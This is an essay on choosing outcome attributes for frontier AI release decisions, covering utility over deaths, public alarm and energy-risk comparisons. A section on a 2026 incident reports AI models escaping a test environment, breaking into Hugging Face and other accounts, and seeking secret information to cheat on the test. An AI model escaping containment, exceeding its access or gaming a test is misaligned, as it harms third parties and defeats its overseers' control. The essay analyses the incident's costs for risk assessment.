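# Choosing outcome attributes for frontier AI decisions beyond expected fatalities

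## The release decision and the terms of decision analysis

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Suppose a developer has finished training one and has three options. It can release the model to the public, release it only to selected users such as security firms and research hospitals, or hold it back for six months of further testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists similar options: deployment, restriction, delay, or more safeguards first. Full release brings the benefits soonest and to the most people, but it also gives access to anyone who would misuse the model. Selected release limits both effects and requires the developer to choose who benefits. Delay allows more testing, but patients wait longer for any medical advances the model might contribute to, and a competitor may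 release something similar in the meantime.

Decision analysis is a body of methods for making such choices when the consequences are uncertain. Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch that handles several kinds of consequences, such as deaths, money and jobs. In value-focused thinking, decision makers work out what they want before they consider the options. For an AI release, both raise the early question of which consequences count.

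### The parts of a decision model

A decision model has four parts. The options are the actions the decision maker can take, here the three above. The outcomes are the different ways events could go under each option. For example, a criminal group might use the AI model to shut down a hospital network, try and fail, or never try. The probabilities measure how likely each outcome is if the developer takes a given option. The utilities measure how good or bad each outcome is for the decision maker.

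Uncertainty remains even when the developer knows its system well. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), a paper on how stakeholders approve AI systems before release, treats deployment as choosing a distribution of outcomes. The same model under the same rules does not always behave the same way, because its surroundings are uncertain and its operation is partly random.

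Any real outcome has endless detail, so the analyst picks a short list of features to record, called attributes, and assigns utilities based only on those. A consequence that no attribute records cannot affect the choice, however likely or carefully forecast it is. If the only attribute is deaths from misuse, a six-month delay can hardly look worse than release, because the calculation leaves out the treatments that patients miss in those months.

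An analyst can unintentionally omit relevant outcome attributes by taking them only from a decision's stated purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes describing a decision by its decision-maker, its purpose and the consequences of error, and considers how the scheme would apply to a treaty under which states would halt work that advances towards artificial superintelligence. It lists the purpose as "Avoid human extinction", but the consequences of error it lists are much wider. A nation that halts by mistake forgoes economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind nations that do not sign. An analyst who took the attributes from the purpose alone would find nothing that counts against a halt, because these losses appear only under the consequences of error.

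Forecasters and safety testers can supply the probabilities, but the decision maker has to supply the attributes and utilities, because they describe what the decision maker cares about, which testing cannot reveal.

### Objectives, attributes, utilities and value trade-offs

An objective is something the decision maker wants more or less of. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of a summer vacation where the objectives are to visit an unfamiliar part of the country, make time for outdoor activities, and hold down the cost. An outcome attribute, or attribute for short, is a scale that measures how far an outcome meets an objective. For the vacation, dollars spent could measure the cost, and days spent outdoors could measure the time for outdoor activities. Only fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake in the decision, need attributes.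 Means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve another objective, do not.

Utility is a number that places whole outcomes, and gambles over them, on a single scale of preference. Suppose the traveller gives the best trip on her list a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she finds a week of hiking near home exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best trip and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the week has a utility of 0.7. A more cautious traveller would want better odds before giving up the certain week, so its utility for her would be higher. Utilities therefore reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as her ranking of the trips.

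A value trade-off is how much of one attribute a person would give up for a stated gain on another. If the traveller would pay up to $150 for one more day outdoors, her trade-off is $150 a day, at least in that range, because the eighth day on a trail may be worth less to her than the second. The developer's trade-offs have the same form but are much harder to state. For example, it would have to decide how much medical benefit it would forgo to prevent a thousand deaths from misuse.

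### Expected utility, and expected deaths as a special case

The standard rule for combining the parts is to choose the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σⱼ p(j | a) × u(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ)

Here a is an option, j indexes the possible outcomes, and p(j | a) is the probability of outcome j if the developer chooses a. The values x₁ⱼ to xₙⱼ are the levels of the n attributes in outcome j, for example 40 deaths, $2 billion of damage and 10,000 jobs lost. The function u turns those levels into one number, the outcome's utility, and must include every judgement about how much each attribute matters. The sum is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

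A much simpler rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. It follows from the formula if the analyst keeps a single attribute, the number of deaths d, and gives it the utility u(d) = −d. Then

EU(a) = −Σⱼ p(j | a) × dⱼ

which is the expected number of deaths under option a with a minus sign in front. The highest expected utility and the lowest expected death toll now belong to the same option. Any other downward-sloping straight line, u(d) = c − kd with k positive, gives the same ranking, because c and k change the units of utility and leave the order of the options as it was.

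Anyone who chooses between options by minimising expected deaths accepts that only deaths count and that each additional death is as bad as the one before. Badness then rises in a straight line with the number of deaths, so an option certain to cause 100 deaths ties with one that has a 1-in-100 chance of causing 10,000 deaths and otherwise causes none. Someone who thinks 10,000 deaths are more than a hundred times as bad as 100 would need a curve that gets steeper as deaths increase. Minimising expected deaths can look like a way to avoid value judgements, but it involves at least two, because both counting only deaths and choosing the straight line are value judgements.

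### Natural, proxy and constructed scales

After choosing an objective, the decision maker needs a scale, or attribute, to measure it. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes natural, proxy and constructed attributes.

A natural scale counts the outcome directly, in dollars for cost or in deaths within five years of release for loss of life. The analyst may still have to choose between natural scales. Loss of life can be counted in deaths or in years of life lost, and a hazard that mainly threatens old people looks worse when counted in deaths.

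A proxy scale measures something linked to the outcome, such as the concentration of an air pollutant when the outcome is the illness it causes. Frontier AI developers already rely heavily on proxies. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safety measures. Using capability as a proxy for risk captures mainly the possibility of harm and often leaves out outside conditions, such as who wants to cause harm and by what means, so the same test score can go with very different levels of danger.

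A constructed scale is a set of described levels written for a particular decision. The traveller choosing a vacation needs one to measure how well each option lets her see a new part of the country. The bottom level might be a region she knows well, the middle level an unfamiliar region much like home, and the top level a landscape unlike any she has visited. In the release decision, people's continuing power to stop, change or withdraw AI systems has no unit of its own, so an analyst who wants to include it will have to write similar levels.

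### What makes an attribute a good one

Keeney and Gregory say that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A scale can meet four of these criteria and fail the fifth, even though they sound similar.

An attribute is unambiguous when each of its levels can be read in only one way. The labels "moderate" and "critical" are ambiguous if nobody has written down what falls under each. One assessor will file a two-day failure of a city's payment systems under "moderate" and a colleague will file it under "critical", and neither will have made a mistake. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives both words as examples of how a developer may express a risk score.

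A comprehensive attribute covers the whole range of possible outcomes for its objective. A scale of deaths whose top level is "more than 1,000" is not comprehensive, because it gives the same rating to an accident that kills 1,500 people and a pandemic that kills five million. A developer who relied on it would have no reason to prefer the accident.

A scale is direct if it describes the consequence people care about. Every proxy is indirect to some degree. For example, an AI model's score on a virology exam is not a direct scale for deaths, because deaths also depend on whether someone intends harm, whether they have a laboratory with the right equipment, and whether the public-health service contains the outbreak.

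An attribute is operational if forecasters can estimate its levels and the decision maker can judge trade-offs on it. The number of lives that drugs discovered with the AI model's help will save over the next hundred years is a direct measure of medical benefit. But it isn't operational, because nobody could estimate it closely enough to distinguish the effect of full release from that of a six-month delay.

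Finally, people who use or review the analysis must understand what the levels mean. Suppose an economist reports damage as the natural logarithm of dollars lost. A rise from 20 to 23 means that damage grows from roughly half a billion dollars to nearly ten billion, but it looks small. The scale is precise and easy for an economist to use, but a board member who has to say how much such a rise matters will probably get it wrong.

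These demands conflict. Test scores are available within days but measure harm only indirectly, while the harms themselves are hard to forecast. Keeney and Gregory therefore treat choosing an attribute as a decision in its own right, and offer a decision model for choosing among natural, proxy and constructed attributes.

### Where the method comes from, and its record on frontier AI

Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, described each consequence as a sequence of numbers, one for its performance on each attribute, as the formula above still does. His examples came from medical treatment and from transport in the Northeast Corridor of the United States. He and Ralph Keeney then spent more than five years on a general account, which they completed at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The resulting book, *Decisions with multiple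 objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976), remains the starting point for the theory. Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) moved the emphasis to the stage before any calculation. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, restate its central argument that objectives should come before alternatives, which are only the means by which an organisation achieves them.

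Many of the early applications of decision analysis were in energy. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* cites a comparison of one power company's coal and nuclear options, an analysis of sites for nuclear waste disposal, and a study of the reliability of electricity supply in British Columbia.

There is little record of decision analysis being applied to frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues list the techniques that risk-management standards offer for choosing between options. Cost-benefit analysis totals the expected gains and losses. Decision trees lay out choices and chance events in sequence. Multi-criteria decision analysis, the wider family to which multi-attribute utility theory belongs, weighs several criteria at once, and robust decision making tests each option against many plausible futures. They write that the suitability of all of these for frontier AI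 "remains largely untested". They are more critical of cost-benefit analysis, which they consider a poor fit where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, and which is difficult to apply to effects on public goods and harms that are hard to quantify. Some developers' safety frameworks do mention benefits. Meta's pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic's weighs risks against benefits when defining deployment standards, but neither practice amounts to a stated utility function.

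Developers and regulators mostly use limits. US aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* reports that many requirements for releasing an AI system act as gates, where one failed check is enough to block deployment and stakeholders judge only whether a proposal is acceptable. Such gates are easy to apply and protect against some bad trades, but they don't help a developer choose between full release and selected release when both pass.

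The closest work to a utility analysis of release concerns the use of AI tools inside organisations. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) compare the decisions people make with an AI tool to those they would have made without it, and include the difference in the expected utility. A poor decision resulting from the tool may harm the official who deployed it far more than a good one benefits them. Lehner and Yeo find many contexts in which expected utility is positive for the intended beneficiaries but strongly negative for the officials and other stakeholders. The calculation can therefore be applied to AI without much difficulty, but the result depends on whose utilities are used.

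Decision analysis may be a poor fit for a frontier release decision. Franco and Montibeller warn that decision-analytic structures suit clearly defined problems better than messy ones, and that an analyst who imposes a structure too early may solve the wrong problem. A developer has many objectives, which may conflict, and Ziosi and colleagues expect them to shift as capabilities grow. There is also no relevant historical record of loss of control over AI systems on which to base estimates. Analysts compared the nuclear-waste sites despite a partly similar lack of evidence, since no repository had ever held its contents for the thousands of years that mattered.

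## Why expected deaths do not capture what is at stake

Some critics of minimising expected deaths object to simply adding up deaths, because a hundred deaths in one accident may be worse, or less bad, than a hundred deaths in a hundred accidents. Others object that people can lose a great deal besides their lives. A nonlinear utility function over deaths can address the first objection but not the second, because it gives every outcome without deaths the same utility. It would score a week in which a cyberattack closes every bank in the country without killing anyone the same as a week in which nothing happens.

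### The shape of utility over deaths

In the 1970s and early 1980s, when governments were debating nuclear reactor safety, several risk analysts proposed that the social cost of an accident rises faster than its death toll. They set the cost of an accident with N deaths at N^α, with α above 1. Wilson proposed α = 2, Ferreira and Slesin 3, and Griesmeyer and Okrent 1.2. The utility of an accident is then u(N) = −N^α. If α were 1, ranking options by expected utility would be the same as ranking them by expected deaths.

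One certain death and a 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths both have an expected death toll of one. Under the square rule, the certain death has a harm of 1² = 1 and the gamble has an expected harm of 0.01 × 100² = 100, so the gamble is 100 times as bad. In general, if the harm of N deaths is N^α, a 1-in-N chance of N deaths is N^(α−1) times as bad as one certain death.

| Exponent | Who proposed it | Badness of a 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths, if one certain death is 1 | Size of a certain accident as bad as a 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths |
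|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (expected deaths) | 1 | 1 death |
| 1.2 | Griesmeyer and Okrent | 2.5 | 10 deaths |
| 2 | Wilson | 100 | 1,000 deaths |
| 3 | Ferreira and Slesin | 10,000 | 10,000 deaths |

The last column matters most for frontier AI, because some forecasts give small probabilities to enormous death tolls. Each exponent equates a remote catastrophe with an accident that is certain to happen, and that accident is a hundred times as large under Wilson's exponent as under Griesmeyer and Okrent's.

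One reason to want an exponent above 1 is that a disaster that kills half a town also takes away the relatives, nurses and employers whom the survivors would have relied on, unlike the same number of deaths scattered across a country. But a regulator who followed the square rule would let 99 people die in separate accidents to remove a 1 per cent chance that 100 people die together. The families of the 99 could fairly object that the rule gave their relatives' deaths less weight.

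Ralph Keeney argued for the opposite curvature, under which each further death in an accident adds less than the one before. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, explains that Keeney started from a fairness preference for risks that fall more equally on individuals. A case with two people shows how this preference leads to that curvature. Under one policy, the first person is certain to die and the second is safe, while under the other, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. Both policies have one expected death.

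Let b₁ be the badness of one death and b₂ the badness of two. The unequal policy has a badness of b₁. Under the equal policy, one person dies half the time and both die a quarter of the time, so its badness is ½b₁ + ¼b₂. Anyone who prefers the equal policy must hold that

½b₁ + ¼b₂ < b₁, and therefore b₂ < 2b₁.

If the badness of an outcome is measured as the number of deaths raised to a power below 1, two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. For the same expected deaths, this measure favours technologies that rarely fail but kill many people when they do. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths is only a tenth as bad as one certain death. Lathrop points out that this seems to conflict with the aversion to catastrophe in some public attitudes.

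The weakness in Keeney's argument is that it uses a count of deaths to express a concern about fairness. Suppose a single coin toss decides which of the two people dies. Each again faces a 50 per cent chance of dying, so the risk is equal, but exactly one person always dies. A utility function over the number of deaths gives this policy the same value as the one under which everyone knew in advance who would die. A decision maker who cares who bears the risk needs to record its distribution separately. Even that may not be enough, since Lathrop suspects that questions of equity belong in political bargaining and that a model should not replace it.

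### What people prefer, and what alarms them

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) draws on several studies to test whether people choose safety rules that prevent large accidents, as they should if they find such accidents disproportionately bad. In one study, respondents chose between a rule that minimised the average number of deaths and a rule that reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Over 70 per cent chose to minimise average deaths. When the researchers described the estimates as imprecise, support for the catastrophe rule rose to about 43 per cent.

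The effect of imprecision is relevant to AI because nobody has precise estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. But it is weak evidence for a steeper curve, because respondents who hear that the estimates are rough may doubt the stated probability and suspect that the real chance of catastrophe is higher. An analyst who raised the probability to allow for this doubt and also steepened the curve would be counting it twice.

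In another of the studies, 21 women rated ten accidents. Their ratings of the suffering largely followed the number of deaths, but their ratings of how worrying an accident was, and how much effort should go into preventing another, depended more on what it suggested about the future. People learn little about buses when one skids off an icy road, but they may learn a lot from a small accident at a new kind of plant if it shows that the operators do not understand their equipment.

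Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that there was too little justification for using any function of N, the number of deaths. They saw an accident as partly a signal of future trouble, so one that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes people expect more and worse accidents. They recommended replacing formulas based on the death toll with detailed models of the events likely to follow an accident.

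These samples alone can't support such a broad conclusion. A sample of twenty-one women is too small to represent the public and leaves out men. Ten accidents allow few comparisons between deadly but familiar accidents and minor but unfamiliar ones. The respondents who chose between safety rules were answering a hypothetical question, so their choices didn't affect their relatives' safety or their own electricity bills.

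*Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) reports a larger test using 108 real events, nearly all from North America, from vaccine injuries to plane crashes. Three specialists rated the physical damage, and a panel of 12 experts judged the political and economic impact. Students at the University of Oregon read short news summaries and rated how badly managed each event seemed, how much future risk it suggested, and what they would do about it. The number of casualties correlated only weakly with the students' perceptions and intended responses, and the researchers removed the direct path from casualties to public response from their model because it was not statistically significant. Perceived mismanagement and future risk predicted the response much better.

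This supports the signal theory with a better range of accidents, but it has its own weaknesses. The researchers found their events through the *New York Times* index, so they included minor accidents only if editors had already found them newsworthy. That would tend to weaken any link between deaths and alarm. The students also predicted their own behavior, and those predictions may be wrong. The impact scores were expert opinions rather than measured costs.

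Government spending can also be out of proportion to deaths. Friedman notes in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that the United States spends over $100 billion a year on fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning does. Lathrop describes risk analysts who conclude that officials are wasting money whenever they fail to minimise expected deaths, and replies that the same evidence could equally show that the analysts have chosen too narrow an objective. Spending figures can't settle which interpretation is right, since a government might spend $100 billion because voters overestimate the danger or because it values public order and confidence as well as lives.

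Not every public fear is a value that a developer must respect. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) warned in *Facts vs. Fears* that people respond to the hazards they perceive, so faulty perceptions are likely to misdirect efforts at protection. If people are alarmed because they believe an AI model can do something it can't, the developer has a reason to correct them. But their alarm can still cause real losses, such as cancelled projects or abandoned services, and the analysis should include those losses.

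### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died in the accident, and official studies projected few or no later cancer deaths. But President Carter set up a commission of inquiry, and the US nuclear regulator tightened its rules for reactors across the country. The undamaged reactor on the same site stayed shut until 1985. Cleaning up the damaged one took until 1993 and cost about a billion dollars.

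With N equal to zero, every exponent gives this accident a cost of zero, the same as a day on which the station ran normally. Expected deaths can capture part of why the accident mattered. If engineers learn from it that a reactor is less safe than they had thought, they should raise their estimate of the probability of a fatal accident. Some of the aftermath may also have caused deaths, for instance where utilities burned more coal to replace nuclear power. But expected deaths still leave out the billion dollars and the years of lost electricity.

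The effect on opinion can last for decades. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Devil's bargain?* concludes that major nuclear accidents can have profound, long-term effects on public concern, and its evidence mentions Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. However, the same report shows that British opinion was fairly resilient after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Witnesses suggested that people blamed an overwhelming natural disaster, or were reassured that an old power station had withstood so much without killing anyone. This fits what Burns and colleagues found about apparent incompetence, since an accident seems to alarm people more when they think its managers should have prevented it.

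### The breach of Hugging Face

A comparable incident occurred in frontier AI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. OpenAI later reported that the models got past the controls and broke into its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the models were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test.

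The direct damage was limited. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that the models also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services, and that OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to those services. Neither WTOP News nor the press reports on the aftermath mention any death or injury. As with Three Mile Island, counting only deaths would put the harm at zero.

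Yet the breach led to a series of disruptive responses. OpenAI deactivated the research model and began a review with outside advisers. In August it paused some of its frontier training and decided to rewrite the framework it uses to judge dangerous capabilities (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Each of those organisations then had to find out whether the activity had done any damage.

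An analyst has to be careful about how much of the lost training time to attribute to the July breach. The August pause also followed OpenAI's conclusion that a new system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI paused training again after a different research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Attributing every lost day to the July breach would overstate its effect, and also listing the September incident separately would count those 11 days twice.

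Loss of trust is harder to establish than lost training time. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Chris Cagnazzi, an executive at the IT company Presidio, who found it "extremely scary" that a leading developer could lose control of a model. The social scientist Hannes Cools told the Associated Press that talk of an AI acting on its own drew some criticism away from OpenAI, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. His complaint is about management, which best predicts alarm in Burns and colleagues' study. These individual reactions are no substitute for a survey of whether customers or the public now trust OpenAI less.

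Outsiders also had trouble checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. Anyone deciding how far to trust those safeguards therefore had to rely partly on OpenAI's own claim about the fixes.

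Some of the consequences were good. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI closed the gaps in its own defences, and Brotli's developers released updated versions. An incident that kills nobody can make later harm less likely, and may also strengthen safety norms if other developers copy the precautions. An analyst who added a fixed penalty for every alarming incident would miss these benefits. It's better to identify what followed from the incident, including the improvements, and to value each consequence once.

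### How the choice of measure reorders energy sources

Adding attributes is useful only if it can change which option looks best. Decision analysts tested this in 1984 with a risk index for six competing energy technologies and found that the technologies' relative riskiness depended on how risk was defined. They treated the definition as a political choice because it reflects how much the people who choose it care about each kind of harm.

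Accident records show how such a reversal happens. *Relative Danger of Energy Sources*, an undated teaching page, gives the worldwide deaths, injuries and evacuations from severe accidents between 1969 and 1996 per terawatt-year of electricity produced.

| Energy source | Immediate deaths per terawatt-year | Damage, in millions of 1996 dollars | People evacuated per terawatt-year | Injuries per terawatt-year |
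|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 8 | 93,500 | 75,700 | 100 |
| Natural gas | 85 | 86.7 | 5,900 | 213 |
| Coal | 342 | 20.4 | 0 | 70 |
| Oil | 418 | 637 | 7,220 | 441 |
| Hydroelectric | 883 | 620 | 34,200 | 195 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 3,280 | 1,740 | 522,000 | 13,900 |

Of the six energy sources, nuclear power has the fewest immediate deaths but by far the most financial damage. Coal does worse than nuclear power on deaths but better on the other three measures. A simple index can combine deaths and financial damage with equal weight, giving the worst source on each measure 100 points and the others points in proportion. On this index, where higher is worse, liquefied petroleum gas scores 50.9, nuclear 50.1, hydroelectric 13.8, oil 6.7, coal 5.2 and natural gas 1.3. Nuclear power moves from best on deaths alone to second worst. Deaths would need about 91 per cent of the weight for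 nuclear power to score better than coal.

This is not an argument against nuclear power. Chernobyl probably accounts for most of its financial damage, and a single disaster is a poor guide to what a modern reactor will cost. The table also leaves out the routine harm from burning coal. Reactor-safety advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noted that nuclear accidents would have to cause about 500 times as many deaths and disabilities as estimated for nuclear power's total risk to equal coal's, although they considered the accident estimates very uncertain. Someone who cares mainly about deaths can therefore make a strong case for nuclear power, but someone who also cares about evacuated towns and ruined land has to decide how much these matter before using the figures to compare the two.

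The US Department of Energy faced the same difficulty when it compared electricity technologies. DOE (1981) kept catastrophic events in a separate category because they may cause fewer expected deaths per year than smaller, more frequent accidents, yet public perception of them can decide whether a technology is viable.

### The case for a single count

A single count of deaths has advantages. Everyone understands what a death is, outsiders can compare the forecast with what later happens, and the analyst has fewer ways to hide a preference. The index above is easier to manipulate. An analyst who wanted nuclear power to look safer than coal could give deaths 95 per cent of the weight, and most readers would not know that a lower weight would reverse the result.

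Presenting risks as plain numbers may also reduce the effect of people's prejudices. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risk and did not know which technology it was. Critics of quantification sometimes go too far; the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, considers several well-known attacks on cost-benefit methods unsound. But she defends weighing many costs and benefits, including those unrelated to deaths, so her argument does not support counting deaths alone.

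A death count is also easier to manipulate than it looks, because someone has to decide which deaths to include. *Risk Indicators*, a report from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, compares energy sources by immediate deaths and discusses delayed deaths separately, noting that the delayed ones are especially relevant to nuclear power. An analyst could greatly raise nuclear power's total by adding estimated cancer deaths over the fifty years after an accident, or keep it low by stopping after the first month. Analysts of an AI release have even more discretion. They must decide whether to count a patient who died because a cyberattack delayed an ambulance, or one who died waiting for a drug that the model could have helped to find.

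Counting only deaths also gives organisations an incentive to shift harm to places where nobody measures it. If a regulator had judged AI developers only on deaths, that rule would have given OpenAI no reason to spend money on preventing the Hugging Face breach, unless it expected a later breach to kill someone.

A low estimate of risk does not necessarily settle an argument. Lathrop describes a plan for a terminal to import liquefied natural gas at Oxnard, California. A competent consulting firm judged the site very safe, but also stated that the worst credible accident, which would require an extremely improbable chain of events, could kill up to 70,000 people. Politicians then required the terminal to be built away from any city, which ruled out Oxnard. The applicant had planned around the technical analysis and had to start again. Perhaps the politicians overreacted, but the firm's low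 estimate did not help them decide how to treat a possibility they considered intolerable.

Fischhoff (2015) argues in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* that setting the terms of any formal analysis involves ethical judgements, and carrying it out involves scientific ones. Readers are less likely to notice the ethical judgements when the analysis reports a single count, such as expected deaths.

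Analysts can use several attributes and still keep much of the transparency of a single count. They can publish the level of each attribute before combining them, commit to the weights before seeing which option wins, and report the weight at which the ranking changes. A reader who learns that coal and nuclear power change places when deaths get 91 per cent of the weight can ask whether financial damage deserves less than a tenth.

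## From a list of AI risks to a set of objectives

A developer that considers more than deaths will probably start from a list of risks. A typical list for a frontier AI model contains misuse casualties, loss of control, concentration of power, economic disruption and weakened safety norms. All five are reasonable worries, but they are different kinds of thing. Misuse is a cause of harm, loss of control is an event, and economic disruption is a result. An analyst who gave each entry its own attribute would count some harms several times and miss others.

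Value-focused thinking includes a procedure for turning a list of risks into objectives. The decision maker first collects concerns from people with a stake in the decision and restates each one as an objective with a verb and an object, such as "reduce deaths". The analyst then asks why each objective matters. If the answer is another objective, the analyst asks why that one matters, and so on until the answer is "it just does". The last objective in each chain is fundamental, and the earlier ones are means. The analyst then draws an arrow from each means to the objectives it helps achieve, so that others can check the reasoning.

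### Collecting concerns

The first step is to list the objectives, and people can miss many of their own. In three experiments by Bond and colleagues, business students left out about half of the objectives that they later recognised as relevant. In the first experiment, 62 MBA students wrote down their objectives for choosing an MBA programme, then ticked the relevant ones on a list of 28 that the researchers had prepared. They ticked 13.6 on average but had thought of only 6.0 of these unaided. When the students ranked their objectives, 71 per cent found that they had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one.

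Some students may have ranked their own ideas highly to look competent. In the second experiment, with 70 executive MBA students, the researchers therefore waited about a week before asking for rankings, so that the students would be less likely to remember which ideas were their own. This time 35 per cent had missed their most important objective. The third experiment involved 28 students who were choosing a summer internship and had a week to think about it. They still thought of only 6.8 of their 14.8 relevant objectives on average. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had thought of 7.4 on average and those they had missed 6.8.

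The students weren't simply rating everything highly, though a long list may lead people to tick things they don't much care about. The researchers had added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. A bigger limitation is that the experiments did not test whether the omissions led to worse choices. They also concerned personal decisions, whereas members of a release committee can notice what their colleagues have missed.

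The same paper includes a case closer to an AI developer's situation. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, which its parent had assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He spent roughly an hour with each, asked about customers, shareholders and society, and let them add to their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them. Only one executive named an objective about the company's contribution to society. An AI developer that asks only its own executives may likewise get a thorough list of commercial objectives and very few about the public.

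Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people identify their objectives. They first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. About half said they had focused on too few aspects, and over a third said they had not thought hard enough. The researchers then asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, and each received one of six prompts.

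| Prompt | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| A warning that people usually list fewer than half of their objectives, then a request to add any more | 2.77 |
| The same warning, with a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
| The same warning, with a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The same warning, with a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
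| The same warning, with four categories to think about | 3.56 |

The plain request to review the list had almost no effect, while the warning made a large difference and a demanding target added more. Across the six groups, students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones. In a separate experiment, showing people a few sample objectives at the start did not help, perhaps because the samples kept their attention on similar ideas. The researchers recommend that each person write a list alone, try to double it, and only then discuss it with others or consult a ready-made list. A developer that opens its first meeting with a slide of the five usual AI risks reverses this order by showing people a ready-made list before they have written their own.

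### Asking why each concern matters

Suppose a committee member wants to stop criminals from using the model to attack hospitals. Asked why, she says that hospitals would have to turn patients away, and that some patients would die and others would suffer. If she says that death and suffering matter in themselves, then fewer deaths and less suffering are fundamental objectives, and stopping the criminals is a means to both.

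The analyst should stop at the last answer specific enough to help compare the options. She could go on to say that deaths matter because they make the world worse. That is true, but "a better world" is so broad that nobody could forecast how each release option would affect it.

The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. Bond and colleagues give the example of students who want more knowledge only because it will raise their salaries, and others who want it for its own sake. So the analyst can't classify a concern by its name alone and has to ask the decision maker.

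The analyst can discourage habitual answers by asking the decision maker to compare two outcomes that are identical, now and later, except for the concern being tested. If she has no preference, the concern is a means. If she would give something up to get the better outcome, she values the concern at least partly as an end. But people may not accept the description. Someone told that safety norms have collapsed but that no harm will ever follow may still imagine the harm, so the analyst should ask the reason for any preference.

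Keeney's *Countering Terrorism* shows what can happen without such questions. Governor Gray Davis of California publicly announced a threat to the state's bridges, and critics said the information was not credible. Davis replied that he would have been kicking himself if he had said nothing and an attack had followed. Keeney argues that the governor's regret is insignificant compared with the public's objectives, which Keeney lists as reducing loss of life, injuries, property damage, disruption, fear and anxiety, and the costs of responding. Members of a release committee may similarly worry about being blamed for a disaster, but a regulator acting for the public should give that worry little or no weight.

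Keeney's list also treats fear as something that matters in itself. Anxious people are worse off even if nothing else happens to them, so public alarm after an AI incident can be a fundamental concern as well as a cause of cancelled projects.

### Misuse casualties

Misuse casualties are deaths and injuries classified by their cause. Suppose 200 people die in one outcome because a criminal used the model to make a pathogen, and 200 die in another because the model gave a hospital bad advice. A decision maker who considers these outcomes equally bad needs one objective for deaths and no separate objective for misuse.

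The cause still matters to forecasters, who have to estimate how likely an attack is and what the attackers want. *Modeling Values for Anti‐Terrorism Analysis* (Keeney, 2007) outlines ways to model the values of both terrorist organisations and the US Department of Homeland Security. A model of the attackers' values helps predict what they will do, so it should be used to estimate the probabilities, not the developer's utilities.

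Separating deaths by cause is defensible. A developer may believe that it bears more responsibility for deaths from the model's own mistakes than for deaths that a criminal deliberately causes, or that murder is worse than an accident. It can then use two attributes, as long as it counts each death in only one.

### Loss of control

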